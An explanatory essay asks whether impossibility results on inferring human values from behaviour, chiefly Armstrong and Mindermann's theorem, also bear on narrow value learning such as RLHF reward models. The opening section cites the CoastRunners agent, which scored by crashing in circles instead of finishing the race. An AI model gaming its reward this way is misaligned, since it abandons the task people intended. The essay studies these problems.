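# Do impossibility results on inferring values apply to narrow value learning, or only to ambitious value learning?

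## What are narrow and ambitious value learning, and what is in dispute?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to have a machine infer what people want from evidence such as what they do, which of two options they pick, or how they rate a result, instead of from an objective that a programmer writes in advance. Written objectives often go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an AI agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives this example and proves that even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not reveal what they want without added assumptions that cannot be derived from the behaviour.

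A common reply is that the theorem is true but is a problem for "ambitious" systems, which try to learn everything a person ultimately values, and hardly one for "narrow" systems, which learn what the person wants in a limited task. Judging this reply requires some basic technical background and attention to the word "narrow", which researchers use in at least two senses.

### From behaviour to reward

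A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. A commuter's policy covers the road she takes on a dry morning, the road she takes in snow and what she does when a bridge closes. A reward function assigns each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes, the planner. A planner and a reward function that together reproduce the observed policy form a planner-reward pair.

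Suppose the commuter takes the slow coastal road every day. She may enjoy the view and be choosing the right road for her, or she may want to get to work quickly and have misjudged the traffic. Both explanations fit the same policy, but an assistant should show her a faster road only in the second case.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to do this rather than simply copy the person. A system that has to outperform people must work from the goal, since a copy does no better than the original. A reward function also carries over more easily to new surroundings, and it is usually a much shorter description of the task than the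 full policy. All of this depends on having the right reward function, and inferring the driver's reward function from her route requires an assumption about her planner.

### The usual assumption about choice

The simplest assumption would be that people always choose what is best for them. Most methods soften it: people choose better options more often than worse ones, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in reward. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, simplified a little, the probability of choosing option c is

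P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule as the least committal description of someone who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead derives it by assuming that the person perceives each option's value with random noise from a particular distribution. Both derivations imply that adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two.

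With two options and β set to 1, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as rewards of 2 and 1, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This ambiguity is harmless because adding ten to every reward doesn't change how the answers rank.

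Most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF is a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. In the usual pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the annotator prefers that answer.

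The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. Often they take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to maximize the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choices. Finally, they train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

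Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same rule. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the routes the person could have taken. A system that infers the commuter's goal from her driving may therefore depend on the same assumption about people as a reward model that developers fit to ratings.

Running the formula backwards, from choices to rewards, shows what that assumption does. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, the fitted gap in reward is about 1. If many of them chose A just because it was longer, the gap is still about 1, but part of it measures length. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β fixed, which treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise, whereas anchoring, framing and other biases push judgements in a consistent direction.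 The rule also does not describe someone who is still finding out what she likes. For that case, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add the assumption that the person's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

The counts of choices do not settle whether a liking for long answers is a mistake or a taste. Deciding that requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as wanting something or as a mistake. Observation alone cannot establish such an assumption.

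### Two meanings of "narrow"

Ambitious value learning means learning a person's values well enough to judge any outcome, including distant and unfamiliar ones. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes a system that learns an explicit utility function (here, the same thing as a reward function) from human behaviour and then maximises it, aiming to make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah treats this as a way to define good behaviour and sets aside how to compute it. He therefore asks whether the system would learn the right function if it had unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data on what a person would do in an elaborate simulation with fake memories of their life so far.

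Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished ambitious from narrow value learning by what the system learns. At the ambitious end, it learns its user's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It might pursue very different subgoals from hers for months or years if those served her real aims better. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals and instrumental values she is pursuing at the moment, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct slips that she would recognise as slips. Where her wishes are vague or inconsistent, Christiano is content if the system does at least as well as a human would. An instrumental preference is wanting something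 as a means, and a terminal preference is wanting something for its own sake.

Shah defines narrow value learning differently, as any method that produces the behaviour we want in some bounded domain, without an expectation that it will generalise to novel circumstances. The system doesn't have to represent preferences, so imitation counts. Learning from people's judgements of behaviour also counts, and can take a system beyond human skill, since people can often recognise a good performance that they couldn't give themselves. Shah ranks narrow learners by the range of inputs on which they behave sensibly. A system that learns which food someone likes is very specific, while one that learns someone's life goals and helps achieve them is very general. A system that behaves well on all possible inputs begins to resemble ambitious value learning.

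The two definitions both cover the Tuesday appointment, but each also covers values that the other excludes, although Shah has said they seem to him different ways of pointing at the same thing. Enjoying a taste is a clear case of wanting something for its own sake, so the very specific learner in Shah's example does not learn an instrumental value. Christiano's examples of people's instrumental goals include staying in effective control of their AI systems and acquiring resources and influence, which people may want as means but which are not confined to any bounded domain.

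### Scope, depth and feedback

The trouble is that "narrow" and "ambitious" do duty for several things that can vary separately. One is scope, the range of situations in which the system has to get things right. Another is depth, meaning how far the preference it learns lies from the want of the moment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) distinguishes four layers here: short-term wants, instrumental goals, higher-order preferences about which of one's motives should govern, and abstract values. (Depth is not the same as being terminal. A craving for chocolate is terminal and about as shallow as wants get.)

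Shah argues that a system guided only by narrow value learning needs new evidence about people while it acts if it is to stay on track over a long period of acting on its own, because people's instrumental values change. For example, someone who wants dollars today will stop wanting them if dollars no longer buy anything. A system that learned that the person wants dollars, but not why, can't know this has changed without new data.

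Three systems show how the dimensions separate:

| System | Scope | Depth | Continuing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling assistant | One person's calendar | Mostly instrumental: a slot on Tuesday, no annoyed colleagues | High, if the user checks each booking and can undo it |
| Chatbot that learns from ratings | Almost any subject a user raises | Usually shallow: which of two answers an annotator likes better on reading them | Intermittent: the reward model stands in for annotators until developers collect new ratings |
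| System meant to govern a city | Housing, transport, policing and whatever else comes up | Deep: trade-offs between residents, effects decades away | A design choice: residents could correct it every month, or its makers could fix the objective once |

The scheduling assistant is narrow in both scope and depth. The chatbot is harder to classify, and it matters most here because value learning has been used most widely in reward modelling. People who call the chatbot narrow are referring to its depth. Its scope is nearly as broad as that of language, and its depth is not always shallow. An annotator who compares two answers about moving a parent into a care home, for example, draws on more than a preference for a writing style.

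Christiano thinks that inferring goals from behaviour works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is more or less right. He thinks driving from one place to another qualifies, but designing a city probably does not. His judgement is about where these assumptions hold, so it concerns the scope of the domain at least as much as the depth of the values. Monthly correction by residents would make a system that governs the city safer to run, but the values at stake would be just as deep.

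### What is in dispute

The reply that the theorems matter for ambitious learning but hardly at all for narrow learning contains at least three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

The formal claim is that the theorems do not apply to narrow learning. This is true only if the proofs depend on long-run values, an unlimited domain, or some other feature that narrow learning lacks.

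The practical claim is that even if the theorems apply, narrow learning needs only weak and defensible assumptions. Christiano comes close to this when he writes that simple error models have been good enough so far in narrow domains, though he also argues that doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes. The practical claim could be true even if the formal one is false. A theorem of this type shows that some assumption is necessary, but few people would object if the only assumption needed were that people who ask for an appointment on Tuesday usually want one.

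The explanatory claim is that people who build reward models have taken little notice of the theorems because their work is narrow. A chapter on RLHF published by Manning, for example, says that in practice the method deals with tractable problems of style and performance and does not attempt to resolve the full complexity of human values. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 theorem, grants in *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* that the result seems of little practical interest, since it is usually obvious what other people want, but argues that it matters anyway. However, builders might instead have ignored the theorems because their products sold and tested well, in which case narrowness would not be the explanation, even if the formal and practical claims were both correct.

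The reply may appeal partly because it conflates two difficulties that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) distinguishes. One is underdetermination, meaning that many different values can generate the same behaviour. The other is generalisation, since human values seem complex in a way that makes it hard to extend what one has learned about them to new cases. Narrowing the domain makes generalisation easier, because a calendar assistant never has to learn what its user thinks about the welfare of future generations. It is much less obvious that narrowing the domain reduces underdetermination, which is the difficulty the theorems address.

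## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

A person's behaviour does not always determine what they want, even if they never make a mistake. Researchers knew this long before Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their paper, and this older problem is easy to confuse with the one they found. Watching the person in more environments removes most of the older ambiguity that matters, but does not reduce the newer ambiguity.

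### When the agent makes no mistakes

The older work describes the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The learner sees a policy that is optimal for some reward function and has to work out what that reward function is.

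Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem to machine learning in 2000 and proved which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when every action a satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

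where P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. In words, there is no state in which the agent would gain by taking action a once and then going back to its policy. Infinitely many reward functions pass this test. One of them is zero everywhere, since an agent that gets nothing from any state can't gain by changing course.

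Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As with comparisons between answers, adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In Amin and Singh's example, four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the agent behaves identically in every possible environment under either set of rewards.

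No experiment can rule out a reward function that is constant everywhere, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may do anything at all. Amin and Singh set this case aside because people who study an agent's behaviour usually believe that it wants something, which is a reasonable belief but not one that comes from the behaviour.

Other ambiguity does matter, but more observation can remove it. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also like a square y somewhat less and pass through y whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. We can't learn which from its behavior in this maze. But if we move the walls, we may find that it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. From that we would learn that it likes y and roughly how much.

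An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can provably recover the reward function to any precision, except for its units and zero point. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, they offer the agent a choice between staying there for certain and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent switches its choice. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A single environment can be much less informative. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with a top reward of 10, the best method that used only one maze was off by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

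### Potential shaping

There is a subtler ambiguity when rewards can depend on actions as well as states. Suppose the commuter gets a bonus of 5 whenever she reaches the coast and loses 5 whenever she leaves it. If we ignore discounting, the bonus and the penalty cancel on any trip that passes through, so they give her no reason to change her route. Researchers call this potential shaping. In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and add

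γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Each step adds the discounted Φ of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it again. Over a long enough trip, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. That is the same for every route, so the best route stays the best.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward function that fits a given policy in a given environment. Their agent is Boltzmann-rational, with the rule applied to long-run reward and not just to the next step. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function fits:

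r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ sets how noisy the agent's choices are, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and T gives the probability of each next state. The function v is the agent's long-run value of being in each state, and the policy does not constrain it.

A policy contains too few independent numbers to determine the reward function. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives four probabilities in each state, but they must sum to one, so it supplies only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward function, one for each state. The ambiguity arises because an action can be attractive for what it brings now or for where it leads, and the policy shows only the combined effect.

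This ambiguity is harmless if the system will act in the same environment, because every reward function on the list leads to the same policy there. It can do damage if the system uses the reward function in a new environment, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons for learning a reward function. The sum in the formula uses the old environment's transition probabilities, so the extra terms may no longer cancel when those probabilities change.

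Because the ambiguity depends on the environment, it can also be removed. Cao and colleagues prove that if we observe the agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, we can recover its reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar for this method if shaping with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same altered reward function. Cao and colleagues add that if the environments are close to meeting this condition, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward.

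Economists reached a similar result in a different way. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on how people make sequences of choices. To get around the problem, Magnac and Thesmar assume that we already know the reward for one action in every state. The policy then determines all the other rewards. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, for example, the action with the known reward is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies its cost. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) have since extended the classification from finite to very general sets of states and actions. In their version, rewards for things that never happen are also unconstrained.

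All of these results assume the planner is known. Amin and Singh's agent always acts optimally, and Cao and colleagues' agent makes random errors of a known kind and size. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption.

### A learner that knows the whole policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner is given the environment and the person's complete policy, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. In their model, a policy picks one action in each state, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and p(R) is the policy that planner p produces from reward function R. The learner's only task is to choose among the planner-reward pairs that reproduce the person's policy.

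Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

So the commuter might hate the sea, or love motorways, or want above all to be late for work. Each of these fits her daily drive along the coast if her planner sends her that way regardless. (Neither the theorem nor its proof mentions how far ahead the reward function looks, which will matter for narrow learning.)

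Nobody's mind works like that planner, but we can't learn this from the policy alone. The theorem shows that to infer values from a policy, we also need prior knowledge of which planners are realistic.

The second half of the theorem is that, conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. This is why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning always has an answer. If we fix the planner, we can solve for the reward function, subject to the older ambiguities. It also means that we may never detect a wrong planner, because as long as it can produce the policy, some reward function will make it fit perfectly.

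Armstrong and Mindermann also put the point in terms of probability. To update on behaviour, the learner needs to know how likely the policy is for each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The term P(p) says how plausible each planner was to begin with. Without it, the left-hand side has no value, and the learner can't update at all.

They regard this as an instance of the is-ought gap. David Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from premises that are only about what is. Here, the "is" is the person's behaviour and the "ought" is her reward function. The match isn't perfect, because what the commuter wants seems to be a fact about her, and perhaps facts about her brain could settle it. But to say that she took the wrong road is to say that she should have taken another one given her aims, and a list of the roads she took doesn't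 include such judgements.

### How bad the consequences could be

Not knowing the reward function would matter little if there were some cautious policy that did fairly well whatever the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues from 2017 to show that there isn't one. Everitt and colleagues studied systems that receive a corrupted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a corrupted version of optimal behaviour, so the same result applies. For any policy π that the system might follow,

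max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where Reg is regret. The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the maximum on the right is over all reward functions and all policies. In other words, whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

A numerical example shows where the half comes from. Suppose that under some reward function R, the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. An assistant follows a policy that earns 4. If the person wants R, the assistant's regret is 6. If she wants the exact opposite, −R, the assistant earns −4 and the policy that was worst under R earns 10, so the assistant's regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, because whatever the assistant gains under R it loses under −R. So at least one of them must be 10 or more, which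 is half the largest possible regret.

This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how likely the bad case is. Someone confident that the commuter doesn't want the opposite of what she seems to want has no reason to worry about the 14, but they need a basis for that confidence. An assistant that settled on R and maximised it perfectly would have a regret of 20 if the truth were −R.

### Adding Occam's razor

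Theorem 1 is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions. The usual remedy is to assume that simpler explanations are more likely, which works well in much of machine learning. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is its argument that this assumption does not work for inferring values, even though the planner that ignores its input looks like the kind of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should remove.

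They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then look at three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, along with a fourth that turns a sensible pair upside down:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward function | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives along the coast anyway |
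| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her policy does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always makes the worst choice |
| The sensible planner, fed the negative of the reward it receives | The negative of the sensible reward function | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and is as bad at getting it as she seemed good at getting the other thing |

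All four reproduce her policy. In the second row, for example, the action with the highest immediate reward is by construction the one her policy takes. In the last row, the two minus signs cancel.

The degenerate pairs are also simple, as Proposition 7 shows. We can start with the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy and get the policy itself by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the first three pairs. If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra lines take 200 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, which is very close to the length of the simplest possible explanation.

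Proposition 8 concerns the last row. If a sensible pair (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its input and then acts as p would. Turning either pair into the other takes very little code, so their complexities are nearly equal. Even if the learner found the right pair, simplicity would give it almost no reason to prefer that pair to the one with the opposite reward.

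For both propositions, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which simple operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum add no more than a small constant c to a program's length. They need this assumption because program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair takes pages to write. They don't give a value for c, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language, though a language in which flipping a sign took a very long program would be strange.

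Two pairs that are nearly equal in complexity can still differ widely in prior probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. If flipping the signs changes the length by 10 bits, one pair is about 1,000 times as probable as the other, but Proposition 8 does not establish which one. Since both pairs predict the same behaviour, collecting more data never changes those odds. The learner's choice between them therefore depends on a small difference in code length that has no obvious connection with what the commuter wants.

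Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help much. Counting running time as well as length would penalize the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that this makes little difference. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy, and a planner that can read the reward function's source code can take a shortcut in the other two cases. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but one could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

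### What they argue but don't prove

Propositions 7 and 8 show that the wrong pairs are simple, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann offer that as Conjecture 9, which states that the complexity of a sensible pair is not close to the minimum. They can't prove it formally because they have no formal definition of "sensible". A definition would come close to solving the whole problem, since a computer could then be programmed to search for pairs that meet it.

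They give three informal arguments. One is that human irrationality contains a lot of detail. In a well-known anchoring experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A sensible planner has to include how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

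Judgements about rationality also vary in ways that the policy doesn't determine. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. Any particular planner-reward pair therefore includes information about who drew the line between wants and mistakes, in addition to the information in the policy.

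Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one. Economists made the most explicit attempt with revealed preference, inferring what people want by assuming that they choose rationally. This is often a good approximation, but it implies that someone who fails at something achievable must have wanted to fail.

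Later work sometimes treats the conjecture as a result. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write that the earlier paper shows that a planner-reward pair has strictly more information than the policy. They express this as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The inequality is correct. We can work out the policy from the pair, but not the pair from the policy, so we start out more uncertain about the pair. But the inequality doesn't establish the conjecture, because entropy measures uncertainty over many possible people, while Conjecture 9 is about the length of the shortest program for one person.

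### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong compare these assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. An algorithm can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone, but it might if someone labels enough cases. One of their labels is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Most of us would never think to write that down. Gorman and Armstrong expect that writing a full list of such labels by hand would be prohibitively complex.

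An appendix to the original paper uses a poker hand to show what else might help. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

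If we could read Alice's mind like a computer program, we might find that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. We would conclude that she wants the money. If the program estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half, we would conclude that she wants Bob. So facts about how someone reaches a decision can separate explanations that the decision alone cannot. But this works only if we are right about what the parts of the program stand for, and that is much harder to check in a brain than in a program with clearly named variables. In real life we would watch Alice in other situations, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but they say it would work only because we already make a huge number of normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people.

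Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". The assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational is too strong, because it leaves out systematic biases, and simplicity alone is too weak. They see many possible assumptions of intermediate strength, and hope that a few minimal ones plus enough data will be sufficient. People do something like this every day when they judge what others want and where others go wrong. They often agree, so they must share some assumptions, which Armstrong attributes to a common human theory of mind.

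### Does the argument prove too much?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics, where most people trust it. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too. One pair has empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Another has initial conditions that already contain all of history, and laws that do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before. The informal arguments also carry over, since the true laws are complicated, they contain information that a bare list of events does not, and physicists have been looking for them for centuries without finishing.

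Kokotajlo argued that the sensible pair might itself be the simplest explanation of the policy. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour may store what she wants and how she thinks, and compute her behaviour from the two. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would have to include that program and would be slightly longer. Proposition 7 is compatible with this. Only Conjecture 9 rules it out, and Kokotajlo argued that the three informal arguments don't establish that conjecture. A very complicated explanation can still be the simplest one available, and extra information doesn't always make a program longer. For example, a program that calculates the first million digits of pi contains a method as well as the digits, but it is far shorter than a list of the digits.

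Armstrong replied by comparing the pairs to compressed files. If two files both unpack to the same picture, and one also unpacks to a second, unrelated picture, the file that contains both pictures has to be larger. The sensible pair gives us the policy and also a detailed account of how far each choice falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs give us the policy and almost nothing else, since they imply that the person is always right or always wrong. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the account of the person's mistakes is unrelated to the policy, which was the point in dispute. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from one to the other, but took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against it. I think Kokotajlo has the stronger argument here, because Conjecture 9 has not been proved.

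Armstrong's other reply is much stronger. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Since the two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. Two theories about what a person wants can also make identical predictions, but if we build a machine to maximise the reward function from each, the machines will act very differently. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. One theory is that drinking coffee is a mistake, and that the person would rather manage without it. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because people who try it act as if they want more. With suitable models of irrationality, both theories fit the behaviour perfectly.

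Kokotajlo pointed out that besides predictions, physicists want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and the degenerate laws give absurd answers. If the only law is a list of actual events, then posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. But the analogy fails here, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Armstrong argued that a physicist with unlimited data and reasoning ability could solve the physics problem, whereas we would still have to decide which of a person's choices were mistakes.

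Another participant in the discussion suggested using what people say about themselves. Someone who says they would be exercising if they were more rational seems to be telling us directly about their planner. Armstrong replied that a remark is also behaviour, and that we need an assumption to tell whether it is sincere. The model supports this, since a complete policy includes everything the person would ever say. Theorem 1 therefore applies to their words as well as their driving.

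Kokotajlo's objection therefore doesn't affect Theorem 1 or the regret bound, since neither involves simplicity, and both propositions also stand. It does undermine the claim in the paper's title, that Occam's razor is insufficient. Nobody has shown that the sensible pair isn't the simplest one, so nobody has shown that a learner who always chose the simplest pair would choose wrongly. Kokotajlo still suspected that the claim was true, partly because a better science of the mind may not divide people neatly into a planner and a reward function. Researchers might instead find many components, and people would then have to argue about which ones an AI should serve and which it should try to improve on.

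Even if the simplest pair did match our judgement, relying on it would mean assuming that the shortest explanation of people's behaviour correctly identifies what they want. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. We could accept the claim and excuse each lapse separately, or we could suppose that the person wants to look as if they care, which is simpler and fits just as well. Kokotajlo is tempted by the simpler explanation, and many people would agree, but no record of the donations could show that it is right.

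## Do the proofs depend on whether the values are long-run or immediate?

We can check the formal claim by making the domain as small as possible and seeing whether the proof of Theorem 1 still works.

### One meeting and two slots

Suppose a calendar assistant offers its user a meeting at 9:00 or at 14:00, and she always picks 14:00. There is one state and there are two actions, and nothing happens after the booking. Her complete policy has a single entry, "14:00". As in the general theorem, each slot has a reward between −1 and 1. At least three planner-reward pairs reproduce her policy:

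| Planner | Reward for 9:00 | Reward for 14:00 | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: picks the slot with the higher reward | −1 | +1 | She wants the afternoon and gets it |
| Minimiser: picks the slot with the lower reward | +1 | −1 | She wants the morning and always chooses wrongly |
| Indifferent: picks 14:00 whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She doesn't mind, and picks 14:00 anyway |

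None of these pairs involves anything after the meeting. The proof of Theorem 1 also works unchanged, because the indifferent planner fits any two numbers in the reward columns. Her reason for wanting a slot doesn't matter either. Whether she enjoys afternoons for their own sake or wants a cheaper train, the reward function has one number for each slot.

Simplicity doesn't help here either, since a program that looks for the maximum is no longer than one that looks for the minimum. A short horizon even makes one of the strange explanations look more plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity argument uses a greedy planner, which considers only immediate reward. This planner is absurd as an account of someone's whole life, but in a choice with no later consequences it is the same as the maximiser in the first row.

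The older ambiguity, which arises even when the agent makes no mistakes, does depend on whether the values are long-run or immediate. Potential shaping moves reward between one step and the next, so it needs a next step. If we set the discount factor to zero in the formula that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch derived, the only unknown left is one constant per state, and adding a constant to both slots doesn't change which is better. So the reply about narrowness is right about potential shaping if we know the planner, but wrong about Theorem 1, where we don't know the planner.

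The two-slot case also has the same form as the data developers use to train reward models. An annotator who compares two answers faces one state and two actions, and the comparison ends with the choice. Annotators disagree, so the model of choice has to allow for noise, but noise doesn't remove the ambiguity. In the Boltzmann-rational formula, the rationality parameter β and the reward appear only multiplied together. If 73% of annotators prefer answer A, the data fit β = 1 with A's reward higher by 1 and β = −1 with A's reward lower by 1 equally well. More comparisons improve the estimate of the product but don't determine either sign. Developers conclude that A has the higher reward because they assume β is positive.

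### The regret bound in the same example

Now suppose the assistant has to book a slot for the user. If it always books 14:00 and the second row of the table is true, it earns −1 instead of +1, so its regret is 2, the largest possible in this domain. Always booking 9:00 has the same regret if the first row is true. If the assistant flips a coin, it earns 0 on average whichever row is true, so its expected regret is 1.

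No rule does better than the coin flip in the worst case. An assistant that books 14:00 with probability q has an expected regret of 2(1 − q) if the first row is true and 2q if the second is. The two add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. It equals 1 only when q is one half, so the coin flip meets the half-maximal bound exactly.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove the bound for any number of time steps and for policies that randomise. Armstrong and Mindermann define policies as deterministic, but add that their setting can imitate random ones. Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each reward function with its opposite, and adding steps changes the totals but not the argument. The proof needs both members of the pair to remain possible, so narrowing the domain would help only if it ruled one of them out.

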